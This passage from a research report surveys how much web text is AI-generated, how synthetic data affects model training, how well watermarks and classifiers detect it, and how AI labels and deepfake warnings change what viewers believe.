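| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most links from important sites | 11.6% |
| Sites with the fewest | 27.5% |

Much of the gap between this study and Pew's 10% may come from what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and only 58% of what Common Crawl collects passed their checks. Their figure for English-only and bilingual pages together is about 28%. If the pages they left out contain no AI text, and the classifier detects 72% of the AI text in the rest, as it did on one large benchmark, it would flag about 12% of all these pages, which is close to Pew's result. This estimate is rough,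 partly because the two teams set the classifier's threshold differently.

A weakness of the October estimate is that it depends almost entirely on one classifier, Open Pangram, and on how well Visokay and colleagues corrected it. They meant to combine it with a second classifier of different design, Binoculars, but on real webpages Binoculars was barely better than chance.

Anyone who collects web text today should probably expect between a tenth and a quarter of the pages to contain AI writing, and about a third of the recent ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before.

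### Why models trained on model output get worse

Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain dialect word. If a model trains on 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. If none does, and each later model trains only on the previous one's output, the word is permanently lost. Very common words hardly ever disappear this way. Over many generations, the models therefore lose rare words, facts and styles, while common ones make up a growing share of the text.

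Shumailov and colleagues made this effect, model collapse, widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated the process for several generations. The output deteriorated into repetition and nonsense. The decline was much smaller when each generation also trained on 10% of the original text.

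When Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) trained each new model on the original human data plus the output of every earlier model, performance stopped getting steadily worse. They calculated why for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the second generation adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on. The total then stays below 1.65 times the first model's error, however many generations follow.

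Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) object in *SynthSentry* that this remedy requires developers to tell real data from synthetic data. That seems too strong, since the models in these experiments trained on all the data, real and synthetic. The remedy requires only that somebody keep the old human data, and Common Crawl has snapshots going back to 2008.

Schaeffer, who had worked on the accumulation experiments, co-wrote a 2025 position paper arguing that the public debate had misread the evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research. In their view, several of the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that poorly match real practice, such as discarding all human data after every generation.

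Given this critique, a sudden breakdown is unlikely, but new web text could still become less varied. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites resembled one another in meaning 33% more than human-written ones did. The AI-written sites' average score for positive sentiment was also about twice as high. The team found no significant evidence that factual errors had increased or that writing styles had become more uniform. Training data that includes a lot of this text may therefore contain fewer unusual or gloomy ideas, even if a model trained on it stays fluent and accurate.

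### Synthetic text as an ingredient

Developers also add synthetic text to training data on purpose. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, most of them from the AI company Hugging Face, had small models rewrite web pages as tutorials, lists of questions and answers, tables or maths problems. They then trained new models on the rewritten pages and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. The table compares two of these formats with DCLM, a well-known collection of filtered web text.

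| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| DCLM web text only | 13.8 |
| Tutorials only | 12.3 |
| Half tutorials, half web text | 14.3 |
| Maths problems only | 15.2 |
| Half maths problems, half web text | 15.3 |

Mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text beat the web text alone, and the best results came at 60% to 80%. Most of the models tested had 1.2 billion parameters and the largest had 6.2 billion, which is small by current standards. The best mixture for a large model could be quite different.

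This material differs from the AI text that a crawler happens to pick up. The developer knows which model wrote it, and every item starts from an existing web page. The developer can also check how varied the material is, which proved very important. When Niklaus and colleagues asked the model Qwen 3 for 10,000 maths problems, 7,619 opened with the same heading. Qwen 3 followed the instructions better than another model, SmolLM2, but models trained on Qwen 3's output performed worse.

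Synthetic data can also do harm when it copies reality badly. In *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), Graziani, Foncubierta and colleagues trained a model to work out the structure of molecules from infrared measurements. Its accuracy fell as they added more AI-generated measurements to the training data.

A developer can therefore include some synthetic data, but it needs to know roughly how much of its data is synthetic, and preferably which items, so that it can choose the mixture and avoid training on thousands of near-identical texts.

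### How much a mark is worth

*Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2026) calculates how much watermarks can help in a simplified version of this problem. A model has to learn how often each item on a fixed list occurs, such as each word in a language, from data that arrive in batches. A share α of each batch is real, and the rest is generated from the model's previous estimate.

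The effective sample size of a batch is the number of real items that would give an equally accurate estimate on their own. Suppose 10% of a million items are real. With perfect marks, the model can discard the synthetic items and learn from the 100,000 real ones. Without marks, it can only subtract the known pattern of its own output and multiply the remainder by ten. This also multiplies the random noise by ten and its variance by 100, so the batch is equivalent to only 10,000 real items. In general, if a fraction α of n items is real, the effective sample size is αn with perfect marks and α²n without any.

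Imperfect marks fall in between. Let ε be the miss rate, and assume that the detector never flags a real item. Marks then multiply the effective sample size by

1 / (α + ε − αε)

The denominator is the share of the batch left after the developer removes everything the detector flagged. Kanabar and Gastpar prove that, with a more general definition of ε, this is also an upper limit for detectors that make false alarms or give a confidence score.

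| Real share of the data | No misses | 1% missed | 10% missed | 50% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 65% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 76% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The last two rows roughly match the current web, where people wrote 65% of recent pages and 76% of all pages. Even perfect marks would make new data only 1.3 to 1.5 times as valuable, so developers lose little by not having them. Marks become important if human writing gets scarce, but they also have to be much better then, because a developer gets only about half of the possible gain when the fraction of AI text that the marks miss equals the fraction of all text that is human-written.

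Current marks for text fall far short of that standard. In the independent test of SynthID-Text, the detector missed 61% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens. With 10% real data, that miss rate would limit the gain to about 1.5, even if every AI company marked its text and let the developer use its detector. The platforms' failure to label 39% of AI-generated test uploads corresponds to a gain of at most 2.2. The strongest image watermarks can have a miss rate below 1% after some kinds of editing, but that rate covers only marked images.

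These multipliers come from a model with strong assumptions. It assumes that the share of real items is known in advance and that all synthetic items come from the learner's own previous version, whereas AI text on the web comes from many models. A developer can't subtract a pattern it doesn't know, so unmarked text could do more damage than calculated, and marks could help more.

Other assumptions may inflate the estimated value of marks. In the model, synthetic items contain no new information, but people often choose and correct AI text before they publish it. The model also assumes that the detector's errors don't depend on an item's content. In practice a text watermark is weakest in code and factual passages, so the AI text the detector missed would be mostly of those types. Kanabar and Gastpar measure the worst-case error in estimated frequencies, which is very different from how well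 a chatbot answers questions. Their result is a better guide to how quickly the benefit of marks shrinks as misses increase than to the size of that benefit for a real model.

### What crawls keep and what developers filter

A mark can help only if it is still there when the developer filters the data. According to Pew Research Center, Common Crawl publishes each page in two forms, one with the full code and one with only the body text. A developer who trains on the text files gets none of the page's hidden metadata. A text watermark may survive, and so may a written notice such as "created with AI" if it is part of the body text.

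The full files may not contain useful metadata either. If only 10% to 15% of pages state their publication date in a field that has existed for many years, a new field for AI use would probably take a long time to become common.

Builders of open datasets mostly filter for quality. In FineWeb, a large collection from Hugging Face, a classifier scores pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and Niklaus and colleagues used only pages that scored 4 or 5 as their high-quality text. The published recipes for FineWeb and DCLM also remove duplicates and unwanted languages, but they don't include a check for watermarks or provenance metadata. Large AI companies reveal little about their filters, so outsiders can't tell whether Google, for example, removes text that carries Google's own watermark.

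In 2011 Venugopal and colleagues at Google proposed a watermark for machine translations, so that a company could recognise its own output among the texts it collected from the web. In 2022 OpenAI described a simpler filter for its speech recognition model Whisper. The filter removed transcripts that looked as if another program had written them, for instance because they were all in capitals.

A company can check for its own text watermark fairly easily but not for its competitors', because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their detectors. If a company's models wrote a fifth of the AI text on the web, filtering out its own output would remove at most a fifth of that text. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether models deteriorate only when trained on output from their own model family or also when trained on output from others. If output from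 their own family is the main danger, this limited filter could be quite useful.

Labels are incomplete even where nobody has a reason to hide synthetic data. Graziani and colleagues used tags and descriptions to measure how much of the data on two sites where researchers share datasets was synthetic in January 2025. They found 0.46% on Hugging Face and 1.84% on Zenodo. The true shares are probably higher, because neither site strictly enforced tagging and researchers used the tags inconsistently.

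### Filtering with classifiers

The best classifiers now do well on ordinary prose. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial classifiers in 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages, all from before 2022, came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three leading models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote the AI passages. They worked either from a short request or from five passages by one of the human writers, whose style they tried to imitate.

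| Classifier | Human text flagged | AI text missed, short request | AI text missed, imitated style | AI text missed, imitated scientific style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

The classifier Pangram missed nearly half of the scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author. Most AI text on the web probably comes from simpler requests, since a business advertising its services has little reason to imitate a particular writer. But scientific text is especially valuable for training, and a classifier that misses a quarter of the imitations there offers much less protection.

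*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an earlier study from the University of Chicago, reached similar results. It tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and on matching texts from four AI models. Pangram flagged at most 0.75% of human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of AI passages from any one model. RoBERTa, an older open-source classifier, flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages.

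The Chicago figures probably overstate the classifiers' accuracy somewhat. Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each classifier and genre using the same passages they tested on. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. Someone filtering a web crawl would first have to sort the pages by genre, and couldn't tune the thresholds this way without knowing which pages were AI-generated.

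Real webpages are harder to classify than standard test text. Visokay and colleagues set the detector Open Pangram toitself flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection as AI-generated. At that setting, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual pages. The false alarms tended to cluster on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates rather than the writing. It caught only 36% of AI text in languages other than English.

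Pangram's newest commercial version did far better, flagging only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022 as AI and catching 71% of AI text in other languages. But its maker charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues could afford to use it only to check small samples.

Suppose a developer uses the free version to filter recent English-only pages, 33% of which contain AI text. If it catches 72% of those pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human-written ones, about 13% of the remaining pages would contain AI text. At the speed that Visokay and colleagues report, one copy of the program would need about 20 months to process the 1.6 billion usable pages in an average snapshot. A hundred copies would need about six days, which a large developer could easily afford. Losing more than a quarter of human-written bilingual pages would be a bigger problem, because a model needs them to learn how languages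 correspond.

Classifiers are much less accurate for some other kinds of training data. Graziani and colleagues trained classifiers to separate real from AI-generated scientific data. Guessing would score 50%, and the classifiers scored 66% for descriptions of molecules, 79% for the molecules themselves and 86% for infrared measurements.

A developer that only needs to know what share of its data is AI-generated can accept many errors on single pages. Visokay and colleagues could estimate the overall share to within about a percentage point, if their assumptions hold, although their classifier was wrong about millions of web pages. In Pew's comparison, Open Pangram and a commercial version gave fairly similar totals even though they flagged some different pages. They agreed on 96% of pages, but most pages are easy cases without any AI text. Pew's agreement score implies that, if both versions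 flagged equally many pages, more than a third of those flagged by one were not flagged by the other.

Myakala and colleagues score whole collections of text. Their program measures how varied the vocabulary is, how many rare phrases occur and how much three small language models disagree about which words are predictable. It compares the results with those for older human text. In small tests, the score correctly ranked collections by how much AI text they contained, even when that text came from a family of models the program had not seen. But using the score to remove suspicious parts risked discarding good text. The researchers also found no loss of accuracy from the AI text at that scale, so they could not show that removing it helps.

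### Old snapshots and selected sources

The cleanest large supply of human text is the web before ChatGPT. Only two of 20,100 pages were flagged, which suggests that Common Crawl's snapshots from 2019 to 2021 contain practically no AI writing of the kind that classifiers recognise. The date Common Crawl saved a page also works as a provenance label. It is better than most labels because an outside organisation recorded it at the time and the page's author can't change it.

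But text from 2021 doesn't cover later events, new software or new slang. A developer can use the old snapshots as a base to prevent the worst forms of model collapse, but still has to find recent human writing elsewhere.

Developers can reduce the amount of AI text in training data by choosing sites where it is rare. A developer that took only .edu and .gov pages would reduce the synthetic share from 24% to about 6% without running a detector. The sites with the most links from other important sites have about half the average share of AI text. But they provide only 2.7% of usable pages, while the two least connected groups provide about 70%. Those groups include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a French roofing contractor and a Florida branch of the Elks, an American social club. Model collapse is a problem because models lose rare knowledge, and leaving out such sites would remove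 a good deal of that knowledge from the training data.

Developers also pay publishers for text, as OpenAI has done to license part of the Associated Press's news archive. A contract can require a publisher to supply only human writing, but the publisher then has to know whether its writers use AI. Visokay and colleagues cite a study of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, in which about 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

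Volunteer projects have the same difficulty. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) reports that classifiers set to flag 1% of older English articles flagged more than 5% of new ones. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality and often promoted their subject, so Wikipedia's editors may remove some of them for those reasons, without identifying them as AI-generated.

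### Marking human work instead

Graziani and colleagues, who work mainly at IBM, propose marking real data as well as synthetic data. Dolezal and colleagues also think verified human origin may work better than text watermarks, which they consider easy to get around. The main attraction of marking human work is that its makers often want credit and so have a reason to keep the mark, while someone who publishes AI text for advertising money has no such reason.

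A scheme for marking real data can be useful before everyone joins. Graziani and colleagues estimate that marking less than half of the real data produced each year could be enough to keep models robust. The estimate is rough because it relies on a formula from experiments with small models, and the formula explains only 59% of the variation in their results.

Kanabar and Gastpar's calculation also applies to marks on human work, because it covers any signal related to an item's origin. Suppose again that 10% of the data are real. If half of the real items carry an unforgeable mark, the effective sample size grows by a factor of 5.3, the same as with a detector that catches 90% of synthetic items. When 65% of the data are real, marking half of the real items adds about 14%, whereas catching 90% of synthetic items adds 46%. Marking human work therefore makes most sense if human work becomes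 rare.

Forgery quickly reduces the benefit. The factor of 5.3 falls to 4.5 if 1% of synthetic items get a false human mark, and to 2.1 if 10% do. The more developers are willing to pay for certified human data, the more reason people have to pass off AI output as their own. The same incentive leads smugglers to get Rwandan tags for their coltan, and a false signature costs even less to produce than a false tag.

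Forgery is easier to prevent in camera images and instrument readings than in text. A camera or laboratory instrument can sign a file when it records the data. Writers have no comparable device, because a person can retype a chatbot's answer into any program that certifies typing. A developer therefore has to decide how far to trust the person or publisher who signed an article.

Checking afterwards whether a person wrote a text is just as hard. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winning story days after awarding the prize, because a journalist had reported that a commercial classifier flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion by the time Visokay and colleagues described the case. An AI developer could leave the story out of its training data and lose very little.

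## Whether labels inform the public

A developer filtering training data can throw away anything doubtful, but a person looking at a post has to decide whether to believe it. An AI label helps with that decision only if the person notices it and understands what it means. Labels may also change how people see unlabeled posts.

### Noticing and understanding

People can easily miss a label. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each participant a single post with a small banner below the picture, and some said they had not noticed the banner at first. People scrolling through a busy feed would presumably miss more labels.

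People who notice a label usually understand its basic meaning. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gamage and colleagues (2025) compared ten label designs. All ten made people think the content was AI-generated or edited, but how much people trusted the label depended on the design. More detail may help. In an experiment with 105 people, described in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), participants considered detailed labels more transparent than basic ones.

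People also tend to believe labels that are wrong. In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found that AI labels made viewers think humans had played a smaller part in making political images, whether or not AI had generated them.

Fewer people understand how platforms decide what to label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people from Europe and the United States. Some had never heard of AI labels, and many assumed platforms would use detection software to find AI images. Only a few mentioned metadata, and some were surprised at how easily it can be removed. Someone who thinks software checks every picture will probably be too quick to conclude that an unlabeled one isn't AI-generated.

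### From "made with AI" to "false"

An AI label describes how a picture was made, not whether the post is true, since an accurate news story can use an AI-generated picture and a genuine photograph can have a false caption. Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people in April 2025 to find out whether viewers confuse the two. Everyone judged the same 24 posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and AI-generated or human-made image. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong or missing.

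| Post | Effect of seeing labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | People rejected it more often |
| True claim, AI image | People believed it less often |
| False claim, human-made image | People believed it more often |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant difference |

People apparently used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether the claim was true. Labels helped slightly with false claims that had AI images, which people correctly rejected 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But overall, the groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Someone with no general leaning towards belief or doubt would get about 58% of answers right with labels, compared with 59% without. That drop was barely statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that labels did not make people better at judging the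 news.

The study paired AI images with equal numbers of true and false claims. Treating an AI label as a sign that a claim is false would work better on a platform where most realistic AI images accompany false claims. News organisations rarely illustrate true stories with realistic AI images, but if they do so more often, this shortcut will mislead more people.

In most other experiments, labels also lowered belief, including belief in true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, who were less likely to believe and share labeled political news posts even when the claims were true. Many such studies recruit volunteers from online panels, who may differ from the general public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) instead used a random sample of British adults, and found that labeling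 a text made it seem less accurate.

Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, however, found that labels had no effect on whether people thought political images were truthful. In an experiment on science posts, labels made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible, according to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*. The effect may therefore depend on the subject and on whether people associate AI with fakery or with expertise.

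### Labels that warn of harm

A platform could instead label posts that are likely to mislead. Wittenberg and colleagues compared these harm labels with process labels, which describe how the content was made. In their two experiments in late 2023, each of 7,579 Americans saw one post with a misleading AI image.

In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. That would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 44th. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34.

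The wording also affected how willing people said they were to share or like the post. "AI-generated" had no significant effect in either experiment, but in the first, the three labels that didn't mention AI reduced willingness to do either. A process label may therefore suit a platform that wants to inform people without discouraging harmless AI art, but it is a weak way to stop a fake from spreading.

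Harm labels require someone to judge what is misleading, which is often harder than finding out whether AI was involved. Sekwenz cites an analysis of COVID-19 warnings on TikTok in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a warning despite being benign, and another 7.7% contained harmful or misleading information but had no warning. However, a harm label can also cover a real photograph with a false caption, which an AI label does not.

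### When viewers know that a video is fake

Even a label that people notice and believe may not cancel the effect of what they see. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made their own videos so that no viewer could have seen them before. In one, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Viewers then rated whether he was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

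The table shows the average ratings in the second experiment, which had 275 participants. The general warning said only that deepfakes exist, while the specific one identified this video as a deepfake. In the control version, background noise drowned out the confession.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |
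| Control version, no warning | – | −0.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was about as convincing as the real confession. With the specific warning, it kept about 37% of its effect, measured against the control version. This figure is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. But two other experiments also found that a deepfake influenced people after a warning, even those who said they believed the warning. One of these experiments used a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

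A general warning also significantly lowered the rating of the real confession, and the specific warning, which was false in this case, brought the average down to 1.29. Politicians caught on camera could exploit the same doubt by claiming that the recording is AI-generated. Sekwenz warns that such denials may become a political strategy.

Clark and Lewandowsky point out that participants had to judge a fictional man in a fictional deepfake. Some may have assumed that the story contained a real crime because the researchers asked about one. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by giving 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a hit-and-run accident, along with several unrelated questions. Some then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician. A warning that the video was a deepfake and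 its content "likely to be false" substantially reduced the accusation's effect, but warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who read only the account did. This case was also fictional, so the study doesn't rule out the problem completely.

Damage to a politician's reputation may be harder to undo than a false belief. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in which fact-checks made people less likely to think deepfakes were real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the ill feeling faded by the end of the week, but that could be too late if the deepfake appeared just before an election.

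Labels on written arguments seem to do even less. In an experiment with 1,601 people, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). The messages concerned policies such as geoengineering and drug imports, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. This result is less worrying than the one for deepfakes, because a good argument for importing cheaper drugs is just as good if a machine wrote it, whereas a fabricated confession is no evidence at all.

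### What people read into a missing label

If some AI posts have labels, viewers may conclude that the others are real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested for it among 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw 12 posts, half of them with images that AI had generated or altered, and judged whether the events shown had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label.

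The label "AI-generated" lowered trust in an AI image by 9.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing labels on some images raised trust in the unlabelled ones by 1.9 points. A "Misleading" label lowered trust in the labelled image almost as much as "AI-generated" did, but its text also mentioned AI, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of warning about harm from the effect of disclosing how an image was made.

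Suppose a platform labels 35% of its synthetic posts, close to the share of deepfakes that carried a label in the August 2026 audit. If viewers assume that unlabeled posts are real, they will trust the labeled 35% less and the other 65% more, so about 1.9 synthetic posts gain trust for each one that loses it.

However, each post loses much more trust than another gains. The next table applies the German figures to different labelling rates.

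| Synthetic posts with a label | Posts gaining trust for each one losing it | Average change in trust in synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | +0.8 points |
| 17% | 4.9 | About 0 |
| 35% | 1.9 | −2.0 points |
| 60% | 0.7 | −4.7 points |
| 90% | 0.1 | −8.0 points |

These numbers are illustrative. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the effect at only one labelling rate, and it may well be stronger when labels are common and people have learned to expect them. With their figures, labelling 35% of synthetic posts still makes people more sceptical of synthetic posts on average. But if platforms label only 10% of the fakes made by skilled deceivers, those fakes become slightly more believable than they would be without labels.

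Some extra trust in unlabelled posts is justified. In the German experiment, half of all posts were real, but two thirds of the unlabelled ones were. A viewer who knew this would have been right to raise their trust in unlabelled posts by far more than 1.9 points. But deceivers avoid labels on purpose, so a missing label is much weaker evidence against a deliberate fake than against a harmless AI picture.

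It is also uncertain how much of the extra trust goes to fakes. Pawelczyk and colleagues found an increase of 2.4 points for genuine photographs and a statistically insignificant 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images. Their participants were young, with an average age of 31, and unusually skilled with the internet. The larger study of political news posts found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, while Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong found only limited evidence of this. Partial labelling probably does increase trust in unlabelled content, but only slightly.

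AI labels may also help misinformation made without AI. The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw AI labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. A propagandist could therefore gain a little credibility from a platform's labels by reusing a photograph from another war instead of generating an image with AI.

### The cost of declaring AI use

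Creators have less reason to declare AI use if a label reduces their audience. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies (Carney, Riveros and Tully; Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer) as evidence that engagement can fall when content has an AI label.

Gamage and colleagues found that labels had no effect on engagement, as AI Forensics did for TikTok. In the experiment with 105 people, adding detail to a label did not reduce engagement, so a platform that already labels content could probably make its labels more informative without losing users' attention.

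Creators may hide their AI use even if the average loss is small, because they can't predict how their own audience will react. Half of the people in the focus groups said they would view an image more negatively if it had an AI label, which might reasonably worry an artist or a news site.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) counts self-declared AI labels among the signals whose reliability depends on social enforcement. To illustrate how much enforcement that might take, suppose a label costs a creator 10% of a post's income, and the platform catches one undeclared post in three and labels it anyway. The creator then earns more on average by hiding the AI use, unless the platform adds a penalty of more than 20% of the post's income. A platform could easily set such a penalty for professional creators, but it would also fall on people whose human-made work was wrongly flagged.

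### What people want, and what happened in Vermont

Most people seem to want labels. Of the participants who saw labels in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% wanted them on real social media platforms and 13.5% did not. In the focus groups, most people thought that platforms should label all AI images, because they found it too hard to distinguish harmless images from harmful ones. European law requires visible labels only for deepfakes and some texts. The participants were regular survey-takers who used social media, so the exact percentages may not apply to the public as a whole.

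Participants also expected labeling mistakes. Among those who saw only correct labels, 67.3% still said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although the question may have suggested that answer. When asked which error was worse, 47.5% of participants said both were equally bad, 33.6% chose a missing label and 17.4% chose a false one. Platforms that accept more false labels to catch more AI images would therefore have limited public support.

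Food labels offer a more encouraging precedent. In July 2016 Vermont became the only American state where mandatory labels on genetically modified food took effect. A federal law overrode them a few weeks later. Critics had said the labels would look like safety warnings and frighten shoppers. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared more than 7,800 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, before and after the labels appeared. Opposition to such food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to the national trend.

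One explanation is that people worry less about a technology when they feel able to avoid it. If AI labels work the same way, the distrust of labelled content found in experiments could fade as people get used to seeing labels on harmless pictures. That would help honest creators but make the label less effective as a warning. The study covers one small state and a short period, and it measured attitudes to the technology, not whether shoppers knew what they were buying.

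A shopper who trusts an unlabelled loaf too much takes little risk, since regulators have judged authorised modified crops safe, but someone who trusts a fake investment video too much can lose their savings. Labels did not stop a viewer in China from travelling to meet "Xiaohai", the AI-generated boy, though a single case can't show how most Chinese viewers understand labels. China has required labels since September 2025, so repeating the German experiment there would show whether familiarity makes the effects stronger or weaker.

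### More labels or proof of authenticity?

Supporters of partial labelling can argue that it helps many people even if it misses most deepfakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues consider the number of labels on the largest platforms already substantial, and add that labels make it possible to filter low-quality AI content out of feeds. Filtering doesn't depend on how viewers interpret a label. If 35% of the posts in a feed are synthetic and 35% of those are labelled, a user who hides labelled posts reduces the synthetic share to about 26%. Someone who is simply tired of AI videos would notice the improvement, and the unlabelled posts that remain do them little harm.

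Critics can reply that labels tell viewers least about deliberate fakes, where the information matters most. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that a label should indicate whether a change is important to viewers, not only that software made it. Platforms already remove much synthetic content instead of labeling it. Sekwenz counted 153 million moderation decisions about synthetic media that platforms had reported under EU law by April 2026. About 130 million were removals and only 1.4 million were labels, although the reports don't show how often the use of AI was the reason for the decision.

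Another approach is to authenticate important genuine content. YouTube can display "Captured with a camera" when a video's signed metadata supports it. Honest publishers have a reason to use such labels, which should make their work more credible. The labels might also reduce the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the extra trust in unmarked news headlines disappeared once "Verified" labels were added to some of the true ones.

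The headlines in that experiment had been fact-checked, but a valid record of a file's history does not establish that the event shown took place, as Jia and colleagues emphasise. Viewers who take "AI-generated" to mean "false" may well take "captured with a camera" to mean "true", and so believe a staged scene or a genuine video with a false caption. A witness whose phone can't sign videos could also face more suspicion than before.

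For ordinary feeds, the experiments suggest that partial labels are better than none, because the direct effect on labelled fakes is several times larger than the side effect on unlabelled ones. For an election video or a report from a war, authentication is more useful, provided that a newsroom or another accountable publisher also vouches for what the footage shows. A platform can use both methods, and could also tell users that an unlabelled post may still be AI-generated. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend teaching people the limits of labels, but it is not yet known whether this would prevent the side effects.
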